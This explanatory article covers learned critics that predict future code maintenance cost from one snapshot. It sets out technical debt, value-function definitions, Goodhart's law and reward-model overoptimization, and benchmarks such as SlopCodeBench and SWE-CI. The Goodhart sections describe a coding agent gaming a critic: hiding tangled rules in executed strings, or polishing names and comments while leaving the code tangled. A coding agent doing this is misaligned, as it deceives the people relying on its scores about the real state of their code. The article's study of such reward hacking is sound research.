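# Learned critics that predict future maintenance cost from a single code snapshot

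## What a maintenance-cost critic is and why one is wanted

A maintenance-cost critic is a machine-learning model that takes a single snapshot of code and estimates what later changes to it will cost. The cost can be money or working hours. When AI systems make the changes, it can also be failed tasks, broken features or tokens, the units of text that language-model providers charge for. The idea has become attractive because coding agents now write a great deal of software. These AI systems split an instruction into subtasks and then write, debug and reorganise code with little human help. Their developers train them mostly on whether the code passes its tests when the agent stops, but a program can pass every test and still be very hard to change.

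### Technical debt

Most programs have to be changed after they are first written, because users want new features, outside libraries go out of date, and bugs surface. Two programs that behave identically can differ enormously in how hard they are to change. If a shop copies its discount rule into forty files, it will notice nothing wrong until the discount changes and someone has to edit all forty.

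The problem is usually called technical debt. The name comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on financial software that compared shipping first-draft code to going into debt. A little debt speeds a team up if the team soon repays it with a rewrite; otherwise, every minute spent on the not-quite-right code counts as interest. Cunningham noted that such code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely.

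Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, illustrates the debt metaphor with numbers. A feature that would take four days in a well-organised program takes six in a muddled one, and the extra two days are the interest. A five-day clean-up isn't worth doing for one feature, because the total would be nine days instead of six, but it saves a day over three similar features (17 days instead of 18). Fowler also notes that interest is due only when someone changes the code, so a dreadful module that nobody touches incurs none. This makes prediction harder, because future maintenance cost depends on which changes are made as well as on the code, and any formal definition has to account for both.

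Fowler also holds that nobody can measure these costs objectively, because nobody can measure programmers' productivity, and that estimates of the costs are not very accurate. Coding agents weaken that objection somewhat, because an experimenter can repeatedly ask the same agent to make the same change to two versions of a program, then compare how often it fails and how much the runs cost on each version.

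### Shore's arithmetic

*You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, an essay by the software consultant Shore, gives a short argument for why maintenance cost matters now. Willison (2026) quoted it on a programming blog in May 2026. The maintenance load from new code is the amount of code multiplied by the cost of maintaining each unit. If an agent doubles a team's output and each unit also costs twice as much to maintain, the new load is four times what it was. If the unit cost stays the same, the load still doubles. To hold the load steady, a team that writes twice as fast needs code that costs half as much per unit to maintain.

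Shore models this over time in a spreadsheet, assuming that each month of coding brings ten days of maintenance in the following year and five days in every year after that. On those figures, a team spends more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months. Halving the maintenance figures delays that point to 68 months, and doubling them brings it forward to 10. Shore then introduces an agent in month 36 that doubles both output and the maintenance needed per unit of output. Productivity jumps, but within about five months it is back to its level before the agent, and it keeps falling. If maintenance per unit stays the same, the gain lasts 19 months. Dropping the agent doesn't undo the damage, since the team still has to maintain the code written with it.

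These inputs are assumptions, not measurements. Shore offers the ten and five days as what a crowd of developers might guess, calls the double doubling an extreme example, and notes that AI could also make maintenance itself take less effort. The field evidence is mixed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, found that development sped up temporarily while complexity and warnings from code-checking tools built up. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) analysed 3,238 commits (saved sets of changes) and found that AI-generated files received significantly less maintenance than human-written ones, although humans did about 83% of the work. Low maintenance can mean that the code is sound or that nobody went back to it.

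The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the second factor, the cost per unit, is unknown, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every patch. A maintenance-cost critic is meant to estimate that factor for each piece of code.

### Rewards that stop at the tests

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding agents, the reward usually comes from unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of the code and check the answer. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than fifty papers and found that rewards based on running the code remain dominant.

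Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, give the standard recipe as a formula. For a task with *m* tests, the reward for a final state *s* of the code is

R(s) = o₁(s) × o₂(s) × … × oₘ(s),

where each *o* is 1 if that test passes and 0 if it fails. A single failure brings the whole product to zero. Xu and colleagues object that this gives no credit for partial progress, and they propose weighting the tests by how many attempted patches fail them. Their version tells bad patches apart much better. It can't separate two patches that both pass everything, because nothing in either formula refers to any event after the agent stops. One of those patches might cost the next programmer an hour and the other a week.

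*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent must build a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to handle Python files. The second request adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the tool can pass the first tests but then have to rewrite much of it as languages are added. An agent that builds a general interface for languages avoids this rewriting. A reward given after the first request would be the same for both agents.

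### From later outcomes to a critic

*SlopCodeBench* is a sequential evaluation, a test in which code from one step carries forward and the agent must change it again at later steps. At each step, Orlanski and colleagues give the agent only the new request and the files it left behind, not the earlier conversation, so early choices can help or hurt only through the code. Those files, such as the search tool's after the first request, are a snapshot, meaning the code at a single moment, without its history or future.

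The drawback is that judging the code from step one requires running all the steps that follow. A proposed solution, distillation of outcomes, is to collect results from the full procedure and train a model that takes little compute to predict them. A laboratory might take a thousand versions of the search tool from step one, run each through to step five, record what broke and the maintenance cost, and train a model on the pairs. The model could then quickly predict the outcome for a new version from its step-one code alone.

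A critic is a learned model that scores work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes the record of a coding agent's actions and predicts whether the work succeeded. One of its training labels is code survival, which here means the share of an agent's lines still present in the final merged change. This label captures what happens to the code after the agent writes it, but only up to the merge, before most maintenance begins.

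The term "maintenance-cost critic" overlaps with "reward model" and "LLM judge". A reward model is a learned model whose score is used to select outputs or train another model. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built one that estimates the chance that an agent has fixed a reported bug, and used it for both purposes. An LLM judge is a language model told to grade code, as when a user asks a chatbot to rate a patch's readability out of ten. It may never have been trained on what happened to such patches afterwards.

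Researchers often grade critics by AUC, the probability that a critic rates a randomly chosen snapshot that later caused trouble as riskier than a randomly chosen one that did not. A perfect critic scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. When Wang and colleagues trained critics only on benchmark tasks and tested them on real users' work, the critics scored between 0.45 and 0.48, no better than chance.

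### Three things that pass for a code quality score

Many tools score code quality, but most of the scores are not predictions. Some are fixed formulas, such as the one Orlanski and colleagues call structural erosion. It gives each function a mass equal to its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with complexity above 10. A program with one function of complexity 16 and 100 lines (mass 160) and four functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines each (mass 20 apiece) has an erosion of 160/240, or about 0.67. Splitting the large function into pieces with complexity of 10 or less reduces erosion to zero, whether or not the pieces make sense on their own. Such formulas are easy to compute and repeatable, but their link to later cost is an assumption. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable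 Than Human Code?* (2026), which followed an initial change with a second one that depended on it, found that traditional formulas generally did not explain the differences in maintainability.

Other scores measure how good the code looks to a reader. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests, some for poor code quality and some because they did not work properly. Expert opinion draws on long experience of what goes wrong, but it is noisy: the same maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had merged, and METR adjusted for this. Nobody followed up to see whether the rejected patches would have been costly to maintain. An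 LLM judge produces the same sort of score without a maintainer's experience.

The remaining kind predicts later outcomes, and only this kind is a maintenance-cost critic in the strict sense. Meta (2025) describes a similar model already in industrial use, called Diff Risk Score. It is a language model further trained on past code changes, and it estimates the chance that a new change will cause a production incident. This is a prediction of a later outcome from code, but it doesn't measure maintenance cost, because code can run for years without incident and still be horrible to extend.

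A judge differs from a critic in the source of its labels, and the same language model could serve as either. Formulas and judgements are the usual substitutes for a true critic because their labels are available immediately. They are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the one that matters, such as erosion in place of the difficulty of the next change. A true critic is also a proxy and has the weakness common to all proxies.

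### Three uses, with rising pressure

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for it. For example, a team paid for each bug report it closes will soon close many trivial ones. This matters more for a critic the harder people optimize for its score.

Of the ways to use a critic, warning a human reviewer puts the least pressure on its score. At Meta, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, used the Diff Risk Score to flag the riskiest 5% of code changes and assign each an extra reviewer. In a randomized trial on over 15,000 changes, the fraction whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by 0.45%. A false alarm wastes some of a colleague's attention. Even so, developers could see the flag and had a reason to get rid of it, and the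 9.56% reflects changes in the score and doesn't show how many incidents were avoided.

A critic's errors matter more when it is used to choose among candidate patches. An agent writes *n* patches and the critic picks the one with the best score, so it selects partly for quality and partly for its own mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures this pressure by KL divergence, which is how far the chosen outputs have moved from what the original model would produce. For best-of-*n* selection it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.2 for eight candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. Shum and colleagues found that, even with at most 32 attempts to choose from, reward models with fewer than about 5,000 training examples could do worse as the number of attempts grew, because one mistakenly high score is enough to spoil a selection.

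Optimization pressure on the critic is strongest when it is used as the reward in training, because each update starts from a model that earlier updates have already shifted towards higher scores. Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized against an imitation, the true score rose and later fell. A critic that works well for selection may still fail as a training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, and found that training was stable with one but collapsed with the other. The model that trained stably had an AUC higher by 0.095 and was three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores matched the real success rates more closely. Labels about maintenance are unlikely to be cleaner than the test results they used as labels.

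More training data makes it safer to optimize against a reward model, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Once *K* passes about log *M*, further optimization risks doing harm, so ten times the data raises the safe limit by only about 2.3. The theory treats the quality of responses as independent draws from a bell curve, and the experiments used general chatbot prompts, so the formula can't be used to calculate limits for code. The result is still discouraging for a maintenance-cost critic, because each label requires a chain of later programming tasks.

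Maintenance-cost critics need to be tested on whether their predictions hold for new code, new maintainers and new models, and whether those predictions stay accurate when a model is trained to score well on them. A critic might learn from small Python tools which snapshots one particular agent struggles to change, and then have to score a bank's payment system that people, or a much stronger agent, will maintain. A model trained to maximize a critic's score could learn to write code that is easy to change, or it could learn to use neat names and confident comments while leaving the code just as tangled.

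## What one snapshot can reveal about future cost, in theory

The cost of changing a program depends on the code, which changes people ask for, and who makes them. A snapshot contains only the code, so there is a limit to how well any critic can predict maintenance cost from it, however much data the critic's developers collect. To find that limit, we first have to define exactly what the critic is predicting.

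### Future cost as a value function

Let *s* be a snapshot. The target for a maintenance-cost critic is

V(s) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … | s, D, M].

*D* is the distribution of future changes, which gives the probability of each possible sequence of requests. *M* is the maintainer, the agent or team that carries out the requests. The first change costs c₁, the second c₂ and so on, in whatever unit the developers choose, such as dollars or tokens. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. E is the average over the possible sequences of requests under *D* and over variation in the maintainer's performance, and the vertical bar means "given".

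In reinforcement learning this quantity is a value function, the expected discounted sum of future rewards for an agent that starts in a particular state and follows a particular policy (a rule for choosing actions). Here the snapshot is the state, the maintainer is the policy, the requests come from the environment, and each reward is a cost with a minus sign in front. Like other value functions, V satisfies a recursion:

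V(s) = E[c₁ + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the code after the first change. So the bill for a change is what the maintainer spends on it plus whatever it does to the code for later. Take γ = 0.9. A quick hack that costs 1 and leaves code with a future cost of 12 comes to 11.8 in total, while a careful edit that costs 3 and leaves a future cost of 8 comes to 10.2. The recursion also suggests a cheaper way to make training labels. A laboratory could run one later task instead of a whole chain and use the critic's own estimate for s′ in place of the rest, though errors in that estimate would then leak into the labels.

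Software engineers already use definitions close to this one. *Echoes of AI* (2025) adopts the ISO 25010 standard, which defines maintainability as the effectiveness and efficiency with which people can improve, correct or adapt a system. It treats the time taken on one adaptation task as a useful proxy, which amounts to measuring c₁ for a single change. The research definition of technical debt, which Wiese (2026) quotes in *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*, covers constructs that make future changes "more costly or impossible". Impossible changes are a problem for a sum of costs, because c is infinite if the maintainer never gets a change to work. Whoever builds the labels therefore has to pick a fixed cost for failure, such as the price of having a human finish the job.

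The choice of γ can also change rankings. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents evolve real code repositories over as many as 20 rounds, and scored them by a weighted average of how many tests they had gained or lost by each round. Their γ is at least 1, and raising it gives later rounds more weight. Over an unlimited future such a sum would grow without bound, but theirs works because the runs end. As they raised γ, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. They scored agents rather than snapshots, but changing γ can also reverse the ranking of two designs.

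### The ranking depends on the assumed future

Suppose the two ways of building the search tool in *SlopCodeBench* have the following costs. For design A, which hardcodes each language throughout, an ordinary change costs 1 and adding a language costs 6. For design B, with its general interface, either kind of change costs 2, because the interface makes everything a little more roundabout. If each future change has a chance *p* of adding a language, the average cost per change is

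A: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 6 = 1 + 5p
B: 2.

B is the better design only when *p* is above 0.2. At *p* = 0.1, A costs an average of 1.5 per change, and B's general interface is wasted effort. At *p* = 0.5, A costs 3.5. Two of the four later requests in the benchmark add languages, so with these costs A would total 14 and B would total 8. If a different author had written four requests about output formats instead, A would total 4 and B would still total 8.

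Discounting later costs can also reverse the order. Suppose two ordinary changes are followed by the addition of a new language. With γ = 0.9, A costs 1 + 0.9 + 4.86 = 6.76 and B costs 5.42. With γ = 0.5, A costs 3 and B costs 3.5.

A critic can't work out *p* from the code alone. The same files could belong to a company that will only ever write Python or to one about to buy a firm that works in Java. Orlanski and colleagues describe every design decision as "a compromise with unknown future requirements", and *Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design* (2026) gives changing user needs as the main reason requirements change. A snapshot does hold some hints. The code might include a note about Java support, and a critic trained on many search tools could learn how often such tools add languages. That gives it an average *p* for similar code, which is useful but may be badly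 wrong for a particular project.

Research on technical debt uses a system's history, which a critic reading one snapshot doesn't have, to estimate which code will change. In *The Risk of Generating Technical Debt Interest*, Digkas, Ampatzoglou and colleagues (2021) multiply interest, the extra cost of working on a piece of code, by the probability that the code will change. They studied a Java quality management system that had been maintained for over ten years. Its mail and data model packages had almost the same interest, $16.50 and $16.22 per commit, but their probabilities of change were 0.50 and 0.25, so the mail package had about twice the risk (8.25 against 4.05). Digkas and colleagues based both factors on past changes because, they say, nobody can foresee which modifications future releases will bring. *Technical Debt Friction for Maintenance Prioritization* (2026) also suggests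 using version histories to find the parts of a system that change often.

A critic could still learn to spot code that is worse under every future, without knowing the roadmap. For example, a third design that costs 3 for an ordinary change and 7 for a language would cost more than both A and B whatever *p* is. A critic could also estimate the cost of several kinds of change separately instead of producing a single number, giving (1, 6) for A and (2, 2) for B, and leave the weights to someone who knows what the customers want.

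### A new maintainer changes the target

V also depends on *M*. Suppose a stronger agent can find every scattered language rule quickly, so that adding a language to design A costs 3 instead of 6 and other costs stay the same. A now averages 1 + 2p, and B is better only when *p* exceeds 0.5. For a project with *p* = 0.3, A averages 2.5 for the old agent and 1.6 for the new one, while B averages 2 for both. A critic trained on labels from the old agent would therefore rank B above A, which is wrong for the new agent. A human who has to search for the rules by hand might make B the better design at a lower *p*. If adding a language to A costs that person 10, B is better when *p* exceeds about 0.11.

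Labels become stale when the new agent improves more on some code than on other code. If it halved every maintenance cost, the old rankings would still hold and only the scale would be off, but there is no particular reason to expect such even improvement. An agent that can process more of a program at once may improve a lot on scattered code and very little on code that was already well organised.

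The models that maintain code are replaced quickly. Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight providers and found that, within each provider, newer models always maintained code better than older ones, with larger gains among the models from 2026. The maintainer also determines what s′ looks like. A careless one may add a hardcoded special case to B's tidy interface, and B's cost is then no longer 2. A critic's prediction therefore always assumes some maintainer, and the critic's developers ought to say which.

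### Error that more data removes, and uncertainty that stays

Let *Y* be the cost that a snapshot actually goes on to incur and *f(s)* the critic's estimate. The average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(s))²] = E[(f(s) − V(s))²] + E[Var(Y | s)].

The term with *f(s)* − V(s) measures how far the critic is from the best possible prediction. More labels and a better model can shrink it towards zero. The variance term measures how much the cost varies among futures that begin from the same snapshot, and training on snapshots cannot reduce it.

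With *p* = 0.2, design A's next change costs 1 or 6, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a perfect critic's typical error on a single change is as large as the average it predicts. Following the code for longer helps, because the average over 16 independent changes has a standard deviation of only 0.5. But this works only if *p* is the same in every project. If half the projects containing this code have *p* = 0.1 and the other half have *p* = 0.5, their long-run averages are 1.5 and 3.5. The best a critic can do is predict 2.5, which is off by 1 from the long-run average in every project. Adding more projects would not reduce this error, but more information about each project would, such as its commit history or its list of planned features.

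A critic can have a modest AUC even if it predicts as well as a single snapshot allows. If half of all snapshots have a 20% chance of causing trouble later, the other half have a 40% chance, and a critic separates the two groups perfectly, its AUC is 13/21, or about 0.62. A score of 0.62 on delayed outcomes could therefore mean that the critic is mediocre or that it has found everything the snapshot can reveal. Running the same later task several times from the same snapshot would help distinguish these cases, since it shows how much the outcome varies when the code and the request stay fixed.

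### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The relationship between a critic's score and future maintenance cost can change once someone starts trying to get a good score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the critic's scores. When an agent writes several versions of the search tool, the winner may be one whose score happened to be too high. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to mark down a high score. Both are right, because marking scores down corrects the overestimate of the winner's quality, but when the errors are equally large for every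 candidate it doesn't change the ranking, so the same version still wins.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes code outside the range where the critic learned its rule, and the rule no longer holds. In ordinary repositories, functions of 20 lines may well be easier to change than functions of 200. A critic that has learned "shorter is better" from such code would also predict low maintenance costs for a program split into a thousand two-line functions, even though it would be very hard to follow.

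In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. Careful teams tend to keep a detailed changelog and to write code that is easy to extend, so a critic might learn to reward changelogs. Telling an agent to write a changelog would then raise the score without making the code easier to extend.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. For example, a coding agent whose reward is the critic's score might learn that the score depends on code but not on the contents of strings, and move its tangled language rules into a long string that the program executes at runtime. The rules would be as hard to change as before, and possibly harder. Manheim and Garrabrant's category includes the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Training an agent against a critic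 creates a similar incentive, and the result is usually called reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by unintended means.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Let a patch's score be *Q* + *X*, where *Q* is its true quality (low future cost means high quality) and *X* is appearance, features such as comments and naming that change the score without making the code easier to modify. Assume that *Q* and *X* are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and σ respectively. An agent writes 16 patches and the critic picks the one with the highest score.

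The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the winner's score averages 1.77 × √(1 + σ²). Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of that is real: the expected quality is the score times Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(X)), here 1/(1 + σ²). Multiplying the two gives an expected true quality of

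1.77 / √(1 + σ²).

With σ = 1, the gain in true quality is about 1.25 standard deviations. If the generator starts to vary its patches' appearance more widely, so that σ = 3, the gain drops to about 0.56, while the winner's average score rises from 2.50 to 5.58. Someone who looked only at the critic's scores would conclude that selection had become more than twice as effective, although the true gain had fallen by more than half. Restoring the gain to 1.25 by generating more patches would take over ten thousand of them. Reducing σ would be far easier, for example by stripping out comments and standardising names before the critic reads the code.

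Improving the appearance of all 16 patches equally adds the same amount to each score, so the choice among them doesn't change. But it would distort a comparison between two agents if only one had learned to do this.

The calculation assumes that appearance costs nothing. In practice an agent with a limited budget of tokens may write polished explanations instead of thinking about the design, and then patches with high *X* tend to have low *Q*. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption that earlier theory relied on. With *a* for the variance of true quality, *b* for the variance of appearance and *c* for their covariance (negative when one tends to rise as the other falls), the real share of a high score becomes

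(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This is negative when *c* is below −*a*, in which case a higher score means worse code. A covariance can't be larger in size than √(ab), so this can only happen if appearance varies more than true quality does. The results for the best of 16 are:

| Standard deviation of appearance | Covariance with true quality | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
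| 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.58 | 0.56 |
| 3 | −1 | 4.99 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 4.33 | −0.72 |

In the bottom row, the critic does worse than choosing a patch at random, but a team that looked only at the scores would still see a large improvement. That row has a strong negative correlation between quality and appearance (−0.67), but a correlation of −0.33 is enough to reduce the gain to zero.

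Bell curves are also an optimistic assumption about the critic's errors, because they make enormous ones very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends critically on how often extreme gaps occur between the measure and the goal, which is the tail of the gap's distribution. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm, and long tails favour the law. Suppose a critic misreads one patch in a hundred and gives it a huge score of random size. A misread patch then gets the top score about 15% of the time with 16 candidates, and about 63% of the time with 100. These errors would barely change the critic's average accuracy.

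### What experiments on reward models added

If independent bell-curve noise were the whole story, true quality would always rise with the score, only more slowly. In the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues it rose and then fell, so something else had to be going on. They fitted the true reward *R* with two formulas, in which *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

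best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at the start, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. They interpreted α as reflecting regressional Goodhart and attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the reward model fails on outputs unlike its training data. They did not expect adversarial effects because their GPT-3-series models were too weak to manipulate the reward model. They warned that the pattern might break down for stronger models, and today's coding agents are far stronger.

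Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning can also help developers decide how often to retrain a critic. If they split training into *k* stages and train a fresh reward model on new labels at each stage, the predicted final reward rises by βd log k. Retraining helps with the downward bend but not with regressional losses. The prediction depends on simplifying assumptions that Gao and colleagues did not test.

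Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, and found that the same formula fit their results when another language model's judgments were used in place of true quality. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

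The 2022 work found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026, the √(log M) rule. Their proof uses the fact that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and for any other response the best guess is the average. The gain is therefore at most that from picking the best of about 2*M* draws from a bell curve, which grows like √(2 log 2M). In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were clean, and the trend held when about a third of the labels were flipped. The exact shape is less certain than those figures suggest, because a plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model.

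The proof assumes that a label on one response carries no information about the quality of any other. A maintenance-cost critic is worth building only if that assumption is false for code. For example, a label showing that one hardcoded search tool took a lot of work to extend would need to improve the critic's predictions about a hardcoded payment system. To the extent that code has such regularities, a critic could do better than the theorem allows. Measuring how widely these regularities hold requires labels from programs that people have later changed.

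## Benchmarks of repeated extension and the labels they can supply

Sequential evaluations are an obvious source of these labels, but their designers built them to rank agents. Training a critic requires labels for snapshots, and an agent's score doesn't convert directly into a snapshot label.

### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* consists of 36 programming problems split into 196 steps called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. Orlanski and colleagues wrote the problems by hand and discarded any that a leading agent could solve in one go. The agent being tested starts with an empty folder, and at each later checkpoint it works only from its own files and the latest request.

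The requests describe only the program's external behavior, through its command line or web interface. They name no functions or internal files, so the agent has to choose the structure. The tests are hidden, so the agent can't infer a good design from them and has to work out the edge cases from the request and a few examples. An agent can therefore fail by guessing an edge case wrong, however good the code it started from.

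A strict solve passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. An isolated solve passes all the tests for the new request, and a core solve has to pass only the tests of behaviour that the request spells out. Isolated solves are more useful than strict ones for training a critic, because one bug left from checkpoint 2 can make every later strict result a failure even if the later changes go smoothly.

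None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict rate, 14.8% (29 of the 196 checkpoints), with an isolated rate of 28.1% and a core rate of 66.8%. The highest core rate was 67.3%, listed under Opus 4.5 in the paper's text but under Opus 4.6 in its table. Newer models have raised the best strict rate only slightly. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in November 2026, GPT 6 Astra had the highest strict rate at 16.3%, three checkpoints more than GPT 5.5, and GPT 5.6 Sol had the highest isolated rate at 32.1%. The leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

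The average cost of a checkpoint grew by a factor of 2.2 from the start of a problem to the end, even though the agents were rewriting a much smaller share of the code by then. Decaying code would produce this pattern, but so would a bigger program or harder requests.

### Erosion, verbosity and the next request

Orlanski and colleagues also score every snapshot with two formulas that the agent never sees. One is structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complicated functions. In Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function had a separate pair of nearly identical blocks for each of seven command-line options, where one shared helper would have been enough.

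The other is verbosity:

Verbosity = |F ∪ C| / L,

where *F* is the set of lines that match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code, *C* is the set of lines that duplicate the structure of other code, and *L* is the total number of lines. The union means that a line in both sets counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 30 duplicated ones, with 10 in both sets, its verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35.

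Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but this comparison is rough because each checkpoint adds a batch of features to a small program, while the human figures come from up to 30 commits sampled across each repository's history.

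A prompt that warned three GPT models against common kinds of bloat improved their code at the start and lowered their average erosion by 34%, 45% and 58%. (Orlanski and colleagues report a reduction of "up to a third" in their abstract, which understates the figures in their table.) The code then generally deteriorated at much the same rate as without the prompt, although GPT 5.4's code improved over the course of a problem. The strict solve rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with this prompt and by 3.6 with one that told the agent to plan first, while the cost per checkpoint rose by about 12% across the two prompts. If low erosion made code cheaper to extend, savings at later checkpoints should have offset some of that increase. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of erosion on cost, though, because the prompts also changed how the agent worked at every later step.

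An appendix contains a more direct test. For each snapshot, Orlanski and colleagues correlated several scores with the pass rate and the cost at the next checkpoint:

| Score of the snapshot | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structural erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
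| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Number of lines | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next request will succeed, and eight variants of the formula did little better. Line count is the best predictor in both columns. Part of that may be an artefact, since programs get longer as a problem goes on and the later requests may also be harder. Still, a maintenance-cost critic that can't beat a line count isn't worth training. There is also little reason to train a critic to predict erosion, since computing the formula directly costs less and the result doesn't predict much.

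Erosion is also easy to lower without improving the code. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) gave agents feedback on complexity while they worked, and their erosion fell. For three of the models, inlining single-use helper functions removed 82% to 92% of the improvement on *SlopCodeBench*, so most of the gain had come from splitting up long functions. Verbosity also fell for these three models, so the feedback had some benefit.

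The definition of verbosity also keeps changing. In June 2026, Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page listed GPT 5.5 with a verbosity of 0.269. By November, the figure was 0.319 for the same software version, cost and erosion, and the list of patterns had grown to 205. Labels based on this score would go out of date even if the code stayed the same. Test results and token counts are safer labels, provided the laboratory keeps the tests fixed.

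### SWE-CI and the weight on later rounds

*SWE-CI* starts from real software instead of an empty folder. For each of its 100 tasks, Chen and colleagues took two commits from the history of a Python repository, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agent has to change the older code until it passes the newer code's tests. Two copies of the same model usually do this together. In each round, an "architect" reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and then a "programmer", which is not allowed to run the tests, changes the code.

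Let *n(c)* be the number of tests that code *c* passes, with *c₀* the older code and *c\** the newer. After each round the agent's score, called normalized change, is

a(c) = [n(c) − n(c₀)] / [n(c\*) − n(c₀)] if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)
a(c) = [n(c) − n(c₀)] / n(c₀) otherwise.

If the older code passes 80 tests and the newer one 100, an agent that reaches 90 scores 0.5, and an agent that breaks things until only 60 pass scores −0.25. EvoScore is the weighted average over all *N* rounds:

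e = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ).

Suppose a hasty agent scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds, because it fixes a lot at once and then keeps breaking what it fixed. A slower agent scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. With γ = 1 the rounds count equally, and the hasty agent wins by 0.50 to 0.43. With γ = 2 the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and the slower agent wins by 0.54 to 0.46. The order flips at γ = 4/3, so the same agents and code can be ranked differently depending on how much weight the scorer gives to later rounds.

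The real rankings change just as easily. In an earlier version of the paper, with 18 models, Chen and colleagues described the MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek models as favouring long-term gains. In the later version, with 20 models, those same models fell in the rankings as γ rose. A critic's developers would do better to store the result of every round and choose the weights afterwards.

EvoScore can't be used unchanged to label a snapshot. A snapshot that has already closed 60% of the gap will probably keep scoring well even if nobody can extend it further, because the score counts the level reached as well as later progress. Using the change in *a* after the snapshot as the label would fix this. The requirements are a harder problem because the architect writes them after looking at the current code's failures, so two snapshots of the same project soon face different requests.

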